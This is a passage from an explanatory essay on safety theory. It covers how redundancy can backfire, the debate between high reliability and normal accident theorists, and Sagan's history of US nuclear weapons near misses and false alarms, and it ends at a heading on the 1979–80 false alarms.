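The fourth feature is redundancy, meaning several parts, people or checks that can do the same job if one fails. A carrier has spare computers and radar antennas, but the researchers were more interested in redundancy among its people. During a landing, nearly everyone involved is part of a constant conversation over several channels. Experienced listeners pay little attention to most of it but react almost instantly when something does not fit the routine. Many officers know several jobs besides their own, so the ship has reserves without carrying extra people. The Navy also packs each carrier with as many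 aircraft and spare parts as it can, in case of breakdowns or combat losses, but the crowding makes it more dangerous to move aircraft around the deck.

### When backups share a cause

The case for redundancy is partly arithmetical, since several cheap and rather unreliable safeguards can together be very reliable. If each safeguard fails 1 per cent of the times it is needed, and failures are independent, two will fail together once in 10,000 times and three once in a million.

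Now suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures are common-mode failures, which disable all the others too. With n safeguards, each with a chance p of failing and a share β of failures from the common cause, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

P = βp + [(1 − β)p]ⁿ

Adding safeguards shrinks the second term very quickly but doesn't change the first. If p is 1 per cent and β is 5 per cent, the first term is 0.0005, or one in 2,000, and no number of safeguards can reduce the risk below that.

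| Number of safeguards | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a fourth safeguard cuts the risk by less than 0.2 per cent, while reducing the share of common-cause failures from 5 per cent to 2.5 would cut it by half. With three safeguards, common causes make up most of the risk once they account for more than one failure in 10,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the true share was lower.

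Dulac and colleagues give the example of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines on a flight out of Miami. The engines were separate, but the mechanics who had just fitted new oil plugs had left the O-ring seals off all three. An engineer who multiplied the failure rates of the three engines would have missed this possibility, because the common cause was in the maintenance.

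The carrier crews had arranged the arresting gear with this problem in mind. Its four engines are in separate compartments, and a different team sets each one by hand. Rochlin and colleagues note that only a mistake in the tower, where the crew had further cross-checks, could therefore make all four settings wrong at once. So the carriers' low error rate may be due as much to the separation of the teams as to the number of people listening.

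### Three ways to backfire

A common cause of failure limits the benefit of redundancy. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) made the stronger claim that an extra safeguard can be harmful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at power plants, weapons facilities and nuclear storage sites. Sagan argued that more guards could make these sites less secure, and described three ways this could happen.

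The first is what Sagan calls a catastrophic common-mode error, in which the additional part brings a fault that can disable everything else. In his example, a second aircraft engine protects a plane if the first one stops, but it might also catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose that each engine has a one-in-100 chance of stopping harmlessly and a one-in-100,000 chance of a catastrophic fire (both far too high for a real aircraft), and that the plane can fly on any one engine. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is about one in 8,300. A third engine lowers it to one in 32,000, but a fourth raises it to one in 25,000. With guards, the equivalent of the fire is an insider, since each new recruit might be working for the terrorists.

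An added safety device can directly cause an accident. Dulac and colleagues report that at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Part of the core melted. The zirconium apparently did not duplicate another part, so the case is evidence about added safety features in general more than about redundancy in the strict sense. It also cannot show that such features do more harm than good overall, since the accidents they prevent leave much less evidence.

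Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people take less care because they believe someone else will do the job. It requires people to know about one another, so it does not affect engines or valves. Sagan gave an example in *On the Brink*, his American Scholar review of Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control*. In August 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wings. The pilots thought the missiles carried conventional warheads. According to Sagan, nobody had double-checked because everyone assumed that someone else would. The plane stood on runways at the two bases for more than 24 hours in total without the special guards that nuclear weapons normally have. If it had got into trouble in flight, the pilots would not have followed the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons,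 which can include jettisoning the missiles.

Shirking has to be severe before a second checker does more harm than good. If one person working alone misses 1 per cent of errors, two people who check independently will do worse only if each misses more than 10 per cent, or ten times as many. At Minot, however, the checkers were not independent. They shared an assumption, and having more of them did not help. It is reasonable to guess that a single person with sole responsibility would have looked at the missiles, but the incident is not enough to confirm it.

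The third mechanism is overcompensation. Managers who feel better protected take on more risk, which may cancel out the added safety or even leave the system less safe than before. Dulac and colleagues and Sagan's other readers in engineering can point to a well-known case, the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986. The joints of its booster rockets had a primary and a secondary O-ring. Those who decided to launch believed that the shuttle would survive even if the primary ring failed, but when it did, it led the secondary ring to fail too.

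### Guards, replies and a simulation

Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security at Harvard, replied to Sagan in the same journal in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004). According to Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires*, Bunn added other good and bad effects of deploying more guards and concentrated on what might raise or lower each guard's effectiveness. Total protection is the number of guards multiplied by their average effectiveness, so hiring more makes a site less safe, as Sagan warned, only if average effectiveness falls by a larger factor than the number of guards rises. If the number of guards doubles, for example, their average effectiveness must fall by more than half.

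Other critics doubted that the guards were an example of redundancy. George Apostolakis, a specialist in risk analysis, observed that one guard may not be able to do the whole job. If a site needs ten guards to repel an attack, the tenth is not a backup for the other nine. Yellman thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. These are fair points, though a site's guards could still include an insider or leave things to one another.

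Security agencies do not publish the data needed to test Sagan's argument, so Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model of it. The model begins with two facilities that need ten guards between them and have eight. Administrators notice the shortfall after a delay and keep hiring until security seems adequate. Without complications, hiring brings security up to its target.

Ghaffarzadegan then added each of Sagan's mechanisms in turn:

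- For common-mode error, the model made infiltration more likely once the guard force outgrew its managers' ability to supervise it. Security rose at first but fell before it reached the target. Administrators responded by hiring more guards, which let in more infiltrators, until the budget ran out.
- For shirking, each guard's effectiveness dropped to 70 per cent when there were 1.2 times as many guards as necessary, and to 55 per cent when there were twice as many. By itself this wasted guards without causing a lasting fall in security, but it made the infiltration problem worse because administrators hired more people to make up for it.
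- For overcompensation, administrators opened new risky facilities whenever security seemed good. This caused no backfire by itself either. Over a longer period, however, it kept the system so close to its limits that infiltration eventually brought security down, even when the terrorists had been weak to begin with.

Ghaffarzadegan concluded that the simulation supported common-mode error and shirking but not overcompensation. This slightly overstates the support for shirking and perhaps understates the support for overcompensation, since neither caused a collapse alone and both contributed to one. Shirking is also more harmful in the model than the conclusion suggests. Twelve guards working at 70 per cent do the work of 8.4 fully effective guards, which is less than ten would do. Administrators can recover the loss only by hiring about 17.

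The bigger limitation is that Ghaffarzadegan had to choose all these numbers. In the model, the chance of infiltration becomes 20 times as high when the guard force exceeds the managers' capacity by 20 per cent, so the finding that extra guards can reduce security is almost an assumption. The simulation does show that Sagan's argument is coherent, and it identifies what the argument depends on. Ghaffarzadegan advises expanding supervision along with the guard force, which is much less gloomy than concluding that more guards mean less security.

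### Were the organizations really complex and tightly coupled?

High reliability theory contradicts Perrow only if the organizations the Berkeley group studied were both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that most of them were not.

Air traffic control is the clearest case, because its designers had already loosened the coupling as Perrow advised. Rochlin and colleagues accept that controllers stay well within the limits of what is possible. So its good record supports Perrow's design advice as much as it supports high reliability theory.

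The carriers are harder to classify. Leveson and colleagues stress that crews in peacetime can delay or divert aircraft, or cancel flying in bad weather, which gives them slack. They also quote La Porte and Consolini, who wrote in 1991 that people in such organizations have "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Full knowledge is the opposite of interactive complexity as Perrow defined it. But events on the flight deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior, which looks like tight coupling. And although people understand the equipment, Rochlin and colleagues doubt that anyone understands how all the tasks on the ship fit together. The carriers probably belong in the middle of Perrow's chart. They are evidence that good organization can manage a fair amount of complexity and coupling, but not that it can manage an unlimited amount.

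Diablo Canyon, which Leveson and colleagues do not discuss, is the group's best candidate for a true counterexample, because nuclear plants are Perrow's standard case of a complex, tightly coupled system. But a few years of safe operation at one plant cannot distinguish between the theories.

Leveson and colleagues also doubt that other organizations could copy the four features. A sailor on a carrier can halt a landing without knowing much about the rest of the system, because the decision can only move it towards a safe state and there is usually little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport the same freedom can be dangerous. Pilots who broke off a landing, as they should when they see a hazard, have come too close to another plane taking off from a crossing runway. Better judgment by pilots would not solve this, since they cannot see the whole situation. The airport would have to change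 its procedures or layout.

The 1987 capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, Belgium, illustrates the same problem on a larger scale. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen found that people had made separate decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their choices would combine, though each decision may have been sensible on its own.

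People also agree about safety more easily when it is the main purpose of their work. A peacetime aircraft carrier exists to practise launching and landing aircraft, and it can stop for the day without serious consequences. Most companies exist to produce something else. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA managers said that safety came first, but they also gave employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station. NASA also could not wait for nearly full knowledge of the shuttle before flying it. At one time the shuttle, which had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems.

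Dulac and colleagues think that war would put similar pressure on a carrier, and they cite the grounding of the *Enterprise* as an example of the effects of combat stress. The example does not fit, because the ship was not in combat when it struck Bishop Rock off San Diego. Rochlin and colleagues suspect that a difficult exercise, which combined two that were usually held separately, was partly responsible. If so, a crowded training schedule was enough to damage the performance of one of the ships on which the theory rests.

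### Reliable parts and unsafe systems

Leveson and colleagues argue that both schools confuse reliability with safety. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it avoids unacceptable losses. Reliable components can still make up an unsafe system, as happened with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The spacecraft's legs produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent, which engineers knew could happen. The software was written to treat such signals as a sign of landing, so it shut down the engines too early and the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, so a second computer running the same software would also have shut down the engines too early.

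This kind of accident is also a problem for Perrow's definitions, because he describes a system accident as an interaction of several failures. It is a more serious problem for redundancy, which protects against random part failures but not design errors. Reactors of the type that exploded at Chernobyl had a calculated average of 10,000 years between failures.

Perrow's critics mainly object that he treats redundancy as the only engineering remedy. They agree that backups add complexity and encourage risk-taking, but engineers have many other methods, and some of the cheapest make a system simpler. Without adding backups, engineers can give connectors different shapes so that a cable can't be plugged into the wrong socket, or fit an interlock that prevents a machine from starting in a dangerous state. The objection is a fair response to Perrow's argument that safety features tend to increase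 complexity, but it overlooks his proposals for redesign.

A better objection is that Perrow should have classified designs rather than whole industries. Leveson and colleagues note that he put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airlines have very low accident rates. Mining, which he classed as loosely coupled, has always been dangerous. The comparison is not quite fair, since Perrow was predicting system accidents and most deaths in mines have simpler causes. A worse problem, which Perrow admitted in a footnote, is that he may have inferred how complex and tightly coupled some systems were from a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. To the extent that he did, his classification cannot explain those accidents, because it was based on them.

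### La Porte's reply

In a 1993 book, Sagan cast high reliability theory and normal accident theory as rivals, calling the first optimistic and the second pessimistic, and tested them against the history of US nuclear weapons. La Porte did not accept the optimistic label. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that he replied in 1994 that the Berkeley work followed up on Perrow's and did not compete with it, a view Perrow disputed.

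La Porte had a reasonable case. Rochlin and colleagues began their 1987 article by granting that the idea of normal accidents was well grounded in both experience and theory, then asked why a small group of organizations seemed to be exceptions. Rochlin later regretted the phrase "high reliability", which sounded like a claim of achievement, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". The group applied the term only to organizations that society forbids to fail, and never to NASA. On this reading, high reliability is rare and expensive to maintain, and most owners of hazardous plants have not paid for it. Perrow could accept nearly all of that, but not the implication that enough effort would make even the worst combination of complexity and coupling safe, which the Berkeley cases do not establish.

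Perrow also suspected that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied. They depended on the Navy for access and thanked it in print as their "gracious host", and one of them, La Porte, was a former Marine Corps attack pilot. These ties are a reason to seek confirmation of their judgments, such as their view that direct abuses of the Navy's promotion system were rare. The ties matter less for events they could observe directly, such as a junior sailor stopping flight operations. Perrow and Sagan worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which are a poor guide to how often people quietly correct problems.

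A more basic weakness is that the group chose organizations for their good records and then looked for what they had in common. Without a comparison to similar organizations that had failed, nobody can tell which habits kept them safe. Roberts concedes the point and retells an army story about a useless habit that survived. Before the Second World War, an officer inspecting a gun crew noticed that one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody could say why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man in that position used to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had.

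Roberts also concedes that the group studied parts of organizations, not whole ones, so its findings don't show that high reliability is a quality of a company. The group studied PG&E's electricity grid and nuclear plant, but PG&E also owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010.

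## Sagan's study of US nuclear weapons safety

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan asked whether the commands in charge of US nuclear weapons had been exceptionally good at safety or had "merely been extremely lucky". The American military had handled the weapons for almost half a century without an accidental war or any accidental or unauthorized detonation, a more impressive safety record than any in the Berkeley studies. Sagan began the work believing that the risk of a serious nuclear accident was remote, but changed his mind during his archival research.

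### An easy case for high reliability theory

If good management can ever overcome interactive complexity and tight coupling, it should have done so in the US nuclear forces. Everyone knew that an accidental nuclear war would be a disaster, and the people who might cause one would probably die in it. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and long-range missiles, had plenty of money and strict discipline. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, first published in 1995, is a debate between Sagan and Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought that more nuclear states would mean fewer wars. In it, Sagan adds that most observers regarded the US armed forces as highly professional and firmly under civilian control. Serious safety problems in such an organization would be hard to blame on poverty or carelessness, and other countries could expect worse problems.

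Sagan also needed the theories in order to find anything. He compared the National Archives to the warehouse at the end of *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, where workers wheel the ark away among thousands of identical crates. A theory at least suggests which crates to open. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, reproduces Sagan's list of what each theory leads a researcher to expect. In shortened form:

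| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Comes first | Competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Makes a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Hides faults and encourages risk-taking |
| Decisions | People on the spot can handle surprises | Complexity needs local control, tight coupling needs central control |
| Discipline | A shared culture produces the right response in the field | Military discipline and isolation do not fit democratic values |
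| Training | Constant drills keep performance high | Nobody can drill for what nobody has imagined |
| Mistakes | Organizations learn from them | Blame, faulty reports and rewritten history get in the way |

The military is a good test partly because democracies accept strict discipline in their armed forces. This gave SAC an advantage that Perrow thought most civilian operators would lack.

Sagan was bound to find trouble because he searched the records where it was likely, and he did not count all the flights, drills and alarms that went well. During and after the Cuban missile crisis, SAC's bombers flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident. Sagan's cases can show that dangerous events happened, and how, but not how often they happened per flight or per year.

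### October 1962

Late on 25 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence. The guard's alarm set off sabotage alerts at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon that meant a Soviet attack had begun, and pilots started the engines of interceptors carrying nuclear rockets. An officer called Duluth, learned that there was no attack, and drove onto the runway with lights flashing to stop them. Sagan retold the story in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021).

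McMullen, Volan and colleagues on the command's staff wrote *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis* soon afterwards. This Air Force history also describes the guard, the fence and "probably a bear", but it places the confusion at Duluth, where the 11th Fighter Interceptor Squadron did not recognize the signal and decided to launch its aircraft. Commanders recalled the jets before any took off, and the Air Force then changed Duluth's alarm system.

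Both versions may be true. The 11th had moved some of its aircraft to Volk Field two days earlier, and one pilot, Dan Barry, remembered waiting on the tarmac at Volk that night and almost expecting to see missiles arrive. Someone might have needed a car to stop the jets because, according to the official history, the Air Force was still struggling to find enough control tower operators for its temporary bases.

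Interceptors scrambled partly to avoid being destroyed on the ground, and their rockets were for use against bombers. Sagan told Racket that there would have been "many steps to all-out nuclear war". He was more worried about having nuclear weapons in the air, each controlled by a single pilot who thought the war had started.

McMullen and colleagues nevertheless call the safety record at the temporary bases "excellent", because only one aircraft had an accident. An F-106, probably carrying its nuclear rocket, ran into a barrier at the end of a short runway in Indiana after its braking parachute failed. This measure counts only aircraft accidents, so it leaves out the incident with the bear.

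At the start of the crisis, SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific because a test was scheduled. According to *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, nobody responsible considered how Soviet intelligence might interpret the launch if it knew about the other nine. This is a weak example of a near miss, since Soviet officers would have had to notice both the warheads and the launch and then draw the wrong conclusion. But, like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, it illustrates how an accident might happen even when every part works as intended.

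In November 1960, pieces of an American Thor rocket fell on Cuba and reportedly killed a cow. Because of this, during the Cuban missile crisis the Pentagon postponed any test from Florida that would cross the island, including a Thor launch due on 24 October 1962. Other tests went ahead, and nobody arranged to warn the American radar crews who were watching for missiles from Cuba.

Those crews were part of an improvised network. The main warning radars faced north, towards the Soviet Union, so the Air Force turned three other radars towards Cuba in a programme code-named Falling Leaves. *Operation Falling Leaves* (Kelly, 2012) quotes Sagan's account of the programme at length. The radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, began operating on 24 October, but its backup at Laredo, Texas, was not ready until the 28th. The third, at Thomasville, Alabama, was out of action for over 16 per cent of the emergency,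 and classified messages from headquarters took more than two hours to reach it.

On the afternoon of 26 October, a Titan II test missile from Florida appeared without warning on the screens at Moorestown. The operators expected to have five minutes or less before a detected missile from Cuba hit. They took a few of those minutes to work out that this one was flying southeast, away from the country. The Air Force then arranged for advance notice of launches, and test missiles seem to have caused no more alarms. Sagan saw good news as well as bad, because a single radar without its backups had identified the missile correctly and the organization had learned within a day.

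In a worse alarm on 28 October, controllers at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a tape that simulated an attack just as a satellite came into view near Cuba. The controllers learned that the attack wasn't real only after the expected explosion did not happen. *Falling Leaves (radar network)* places the tape at the New Jersey site and mentions another unidentified track, over Georgia, later that day.

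The official reports on Falling Leaves mentioned no serious false warnings, and one recommended setting up the network again in any future crisis. Sagan found at least three such warnings in the operators' logs, unit histories and interviews. If he had relied only on the official reports, Falling Leaves would have counted as a success for high reliability theory.

There were many other incidents during the crisis. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them on their own, and someone later altered the evidence to keep senior commanders from finding out. On 27 October, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia during one of the routine air-sampling flights that nobody had thought to cancel. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* quotes President Kennedy's complaint that there is "always some SOB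 who doesn't get the word".

### The bomber over Thule

Thule, in Greenland, had one of the big radars that watched for Soviet missiles. SAC planned to get its bombers into the air as soon as it had warning of an attack. If it lost contact with Thule, commanders would have to decide whether the communications had failed or a Soviet warhead had destroyed the base. NORAD installed "bomb alarm" sensors there to report any nuclear explosion. SAC wanted further confirmation from a source it controlled, so it also kept a B-52 bomber circling over the base. These bombers carried hydrogen bombs because they were part of the airborne alert force.

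On 21 January 1968, a fire broke out in the cabin of the B-52 on this mission. The crew bailed out, and the plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in its four bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

If the plane had crashed beside the radar and one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion, SAC would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, and the sensors would have reported a nuclear blast. SAC would have had three signs of an attack, all caused by the crash of the plane it had sent to prevent a mistake. *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* reports that nobody in the Pentagon or at SAC headquarters had imagined this. It is probably the best example in the literature of redundancy backfiring, because the extra safeguard would have both created the error and appeared to confirm it.

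The crash happened, but the rest of the sequence did not, and some of it was improbable. The historian Wellerstein (2014) explains in *Accidents and the bomb* that a nuclear explosion normally requires the conventional explosives around the core to go off very symmetrically. If they go off at one point, as they might in a crash, most designs only scatter radioactive material. A nuclear explosion caused by fire is harder to rule out. Engineers at the Sandia laboratory, which worked on weapon safety, found that heat could melt the wiring of some bombs and connect the battery to the firing circuit, which would then activate as if someone had dropped the bomb on a target. Even then, leaders would have had to mistake the explosion for an attack, and they could have recalled any bombers they sent up.

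In October 1962, the same signals would have been much harder to doubt. After the crash, civilian officials ended the airborne alert programme, but SAC kept planning to fly armed B-52s over Thule in future crises, when a false signal would do the most harm.

### The limits of safety

Sagan did not think the officers were incompetent. In the closing pages of his book, which Milan reproduces in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that the military was less successful than people thought, but had "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He blames "the inherent limits of organizational safety".

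Political leaders wanted nuclear forces that could always strike at a moment's notice, even after a devastating attack, and that would never have a serious accident. Meeting both demands was close to impossible, a problem the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma. SAC could not simply follow Perrow's advice and loosen the coupling, because designers had tightly coupled the system on purpose so that it could retaliate in time.

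Sagan's explanation combines Perrow's two structural properties with two ideas about organizations. The first is bounded rationality, which means that people and organizations make decisions with limited attention, memory and ability to calculate. Perrow's argument already relied on this idea, because an organization that could foresee everything would have no system accidents. Sagan developed its implications for routines. Large organizations follow standard procedures, and their members look for danger where their experience and current job direct them. The events of October 1962 fit this explanation well. Pentagon officials considered how a Florida launch would look on Cuban radar but forgot to consider how it would look on American radar, and the crews at Vandenberg kept to their schedule.

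The other idea, which Sagan presents as his own addition, is that an organization consists of groups with different interests. Some senior people may care most about safety while others care about output, their unit's size or their careers. SAC's wish to control its own warning helps explain the bombers over Thule. As another example, Borrie says that in the 1970s the Air Force resisted fitting more safety devices to its warheads because it preferred to spend the money on new weapons. This focus on group interests brings Sagan's theory closer than Perrow's to the incentive explanation. Perrow did not seem to object, and wrote in a review that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

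### Schlosser's list and the Damascus explosion

Sagan worked from the documents he could get declassified by the early 1990s. Eric Schlosser, an investigative journalist, obtained many more for his book *Command and Control* (2013). *MAD Fiction* (Blair, 2014), a review by a leading specialist on nuclear command systems, singles out a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. It counts 32 serious accidents, or about one every seven months. Since an incident can be trivial, the count of serious accidents is the more worrying figure. Neither figure includes false alarms, such as those of 1979 and 1980 that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* documents.

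In one of the best-known accidents, two four-megaton bombs fell from a B-52 over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. One began its detonation sequence, and according to Borrie, a low-voltage switch was the only safety device that did not fail.

In The American Scholar, Sagan retells Schlosser's main story, the explosion of a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, in September 1980. A 21-year-old repairman dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 70 feet, bounced into the missile and pierced its skin, and fuel sprayed out. The missile held about 85,000 pounds of fuel and 163,000 pounds of the oxidizer that burns it, and carried a nine-megaton warhead, over 600 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. As fuel vapour filled the silo, the local commander wanted to open the hatch to let it out. SAC headquarters refused, for fear that an explosion with the hatch open would throw the warhead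 into someone's backyard.

Two mechanics, Jeff Kennedy and David Livingston, went in to look for a way to stop the leak. Livingston switched on a fan, a spark from it lit the vapour, and the missile exploded through the closed hatch. The warhead landed about 200 yards away without detonating. Livingston died of his injuries. The Air Force said nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but Kennedy strongly disputed this.

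The case fits Perrow's dilemma about control better than his definition of a system accident. Distant commanders overruled the person at the site, and the closed hatch did not keep the warhead in, though nobody can be sure that opening it would have prevented the explosion. But a rocket fuel leak can obviously lead to a fire, so at least the first steps belong to a component failure accident. Borrie writes that the United States had also kept the ageing Titans longer than was safe, partly as bargaining chips for arms talks with the Soviet Union. That choice had little to do with complexity.

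If the warhead had detonated, it might have killed or injured a few thousand people nearby, and Blair thought fallout could have killed hundreds of thousands more, depending on the weather. Blair was a fierce critic of the American nuclear posture, and his judgments are stronger than Schlosser's evidence strictly requires. Wellerstein had expected to find Schlosser's book alarmist, but he checked it and found very few errors. What disturbed Wellerstein most was how little the Air Force and the safety engineers at Sandia told each other. The officers who were surest that the weapons were safe did not know how the engineers had reached their figures, and after a while the Air Force stopped telling the engineers about all the accidents.

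Damascus and earlier accidents led to better designs. Newer missiles use solid fuel, newer warheads contain explosives that are harder to set off, and special links in the circuits keep a warhead from detonating in a fire or a fall. These changes make Goldsboro and Damascus poor guides to the weapons of 2026. They do less to prevent mistakes in handling weapons, like the mix-up over the missiles at Minot in 2007, or mistakes in warning of attacks. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to withdraw the warning. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile without a nuclear warhead into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state, which did not retaliate.

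### Did the safeguards work?

A high reliability theorist could count almost all of these events as successes. An officer at Volk Field kept aircraft from taking off on a false alarm, and the crew at Moorestown recognized a friendly missile. Borrie draws the opposite conclusion from 13 incidents of near nuclear use between 1962 and 2002 listed by the British institute Chatham House. In many such cases, he writes, systems failed or gave ambiguous signals, and only the judgment of individuals prevented nuclear use. But organizations select and train those individuals, and people who question an alarm are much like the sailors whom the Berkeley group admired for stopping flight operations on their own authority.

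How far each event is evidence of safety depends on what stopped it and whether that would be there next time. Radar operators can usually tell where a missile is heading if they have a few minutes, so the Titan II alarm on 26 October is fair evidence that a safeguard worked. The Tampa alarm is not, because the controllers learned it was false from the lack of an explosion. At Goldsboro, the last switch was a real safeguard, but the other devices had failed in the same crash, so its success is little reason to trust the safety devices as a group. At Thule, the design of the bombs may have prevented a nuclear explosion, while the distance between the wreck and the radar may have been luck.

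The yearly risk of a catastrophe is the number of near misses per year multiplied by the chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. Sagan showed that the first number was higher than almost anyone outside the military had believed. The second is hard to estimate because no near miss has led to nuclear use. If each of Chatham House's 13 incidents had a one-in-20 chance of doing so, there would still be a 51 per cent chance that none did. At 95 per cent confidence, 13 incidents without nuclear use rule out only a chance above about 21 per cent per incident. Even that limit assumes the incidents were alike and independent, although three of them happened in the same month. Sagan was therefore right to raise his estimate of the danger, but the near misses alone aren't enough to determine by how much.

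In "A Strawman Speaks Up", his 1994 reply to the book, La Porte objected to the test itself. His objection has some force, because the Berkeley group described organizations that value safety as much as performance, while SAC existed to be ready for war. If safety did not come first at SAC, high reliability theory made no firm prediction about it, and nuclear weapons were not such an easy case for the theory.

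However, if every organization that gets into trouble is judged never to have qualified, no accident can count against the theory. And if the people in charge of hydrogen bombs did not put safety first, it is hard to see why the owners of a chemical plant would. With this defence, the theory still holds as a description of a few unusual organizations, which may be all that La Porte wanted, but it loses most of the reassurance that others had taken from it.

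Sagan's own material illustrates the difference between reliability and safety better than most of Leveson and colleagues' examples. "Always" is a demand for reliability and "never" a demand for safety. Being able to launch a missile within two minutes makes it more reliable, but leaves less time to discover that the warning came from a test tape.

### Eighty-one years without an accidental war

The near misses did not persuade Waltz. He argued that states have every incentive to look after their nuclear weapons, and that all countries "have so far been able to control them." Sagan replied that the burden of proof should fall on those who expect safety to last, and that they could not rely on "a perfect safety record that never really existed". Even a perfect record would be only weak evidence of future safety.

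Between 1945 and 2026, the world went 81 years without an accidental nuclear war. If the chance of one is p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)⁸¹. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.6 per cent, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence the record rules out only yearly chances above that. Much smaller risks would still be intolerable over a century:

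| Yearly chance of accidental nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 5% | 97% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 1% |

Someone who initially thought 1 per cent and 0.01 per cent equally likely should now favour the lower figure by only about two to one. The true limit is also slightly higher, at 3.8 per cent rather than 3.6, because there was no second nuclear power to fight until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, which leaves only 77 years of evidence.

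The chance also varies from year to year. Two weeks in October 1962 may have been more dangerous than all of the 1990s, so the record depends heavily on how many such crises there were. Borrie borrows an illustration from the writer Nassim Taleb, who adapted it from Bertrand Russell. A farmer feeds a turkey every day, and each meal strengthens its belief that people are kind, until the farmer kills it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. Europeans made a similar mistake before 1914, after a century without a war on the scale of Napoleon's.

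The record is also hard to interpret because only survivors can look back on it. If an accidental nuclear war would kill everyone, historians would always find no such war in the record, however large the risk had been. The effect is weaker if some people would survive. Suppose that one person in ten would, and that people reason as if they were a random member of everyone who might be considering the question. The highest yearly chance of such a war compatible with the record then rises from 3.6 per cent to about 6.3 per cent.

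Not everyone accepts this reasoning. In the philosopher John Leslie's example, a prisoner faces a large firing squad and every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but may still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By analogy, people who are still alive after 81 years have some reason to think the risk was low.

The problem hardly arises for the accidental explosion of a single weapon, because nearly everyone would survive to record it. The absence of such explosions can therefore be taken at face value, but it is still weak evidence of safety. Even if each of the 32 serious accidents on Schlosser's list had a one-in-11 chance of causing a nuclear explosion, there was about a 5 per cent chance that none would.

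## Why organizations fail to learn from warnings

Every near miss in Sagan's history was also a warning. Whether those warnings made the weapons safer depended on what the people in charge learned from them, and Sagan thought large organizations were generally bad at learning.

Organizational learning is a lasting change in an organization's routines that comes from experience and makes accidents less likely or less harmful. One employee understanding a problem is not enough, because that employee may leave while the routine stays the same. An organization fails to learn when it receives a warning it could have understood with the time and methods available, but keeps operating in the same dangerous way. An accident alone does not prove that an organization failed to learn, since there may have been no usable warning.

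Organizations can also learn too narrowly. If they replace a faulty valve without finding out why nobody could tell it was open, they prevent one accident but may leave the cause of many others in place. ESReDA's *Barriers to Learning from Incidents and Accidents* (2015), a European guide for safety managers, lists investigations that stop at direct causes, under-reporting, and the loss of expertise among the symptoms of failure to learn.

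Sagan described four obstacles to learning from warnings. The causes of an event are often ambiguous, so people can choose the lesson that suits them. Investigations are political because someone may get the blame. Reports are incomplete or flattering because the people who made the mistake often write them. Secrecy keeps people in one part of an organization from learning what people in another part know.

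### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

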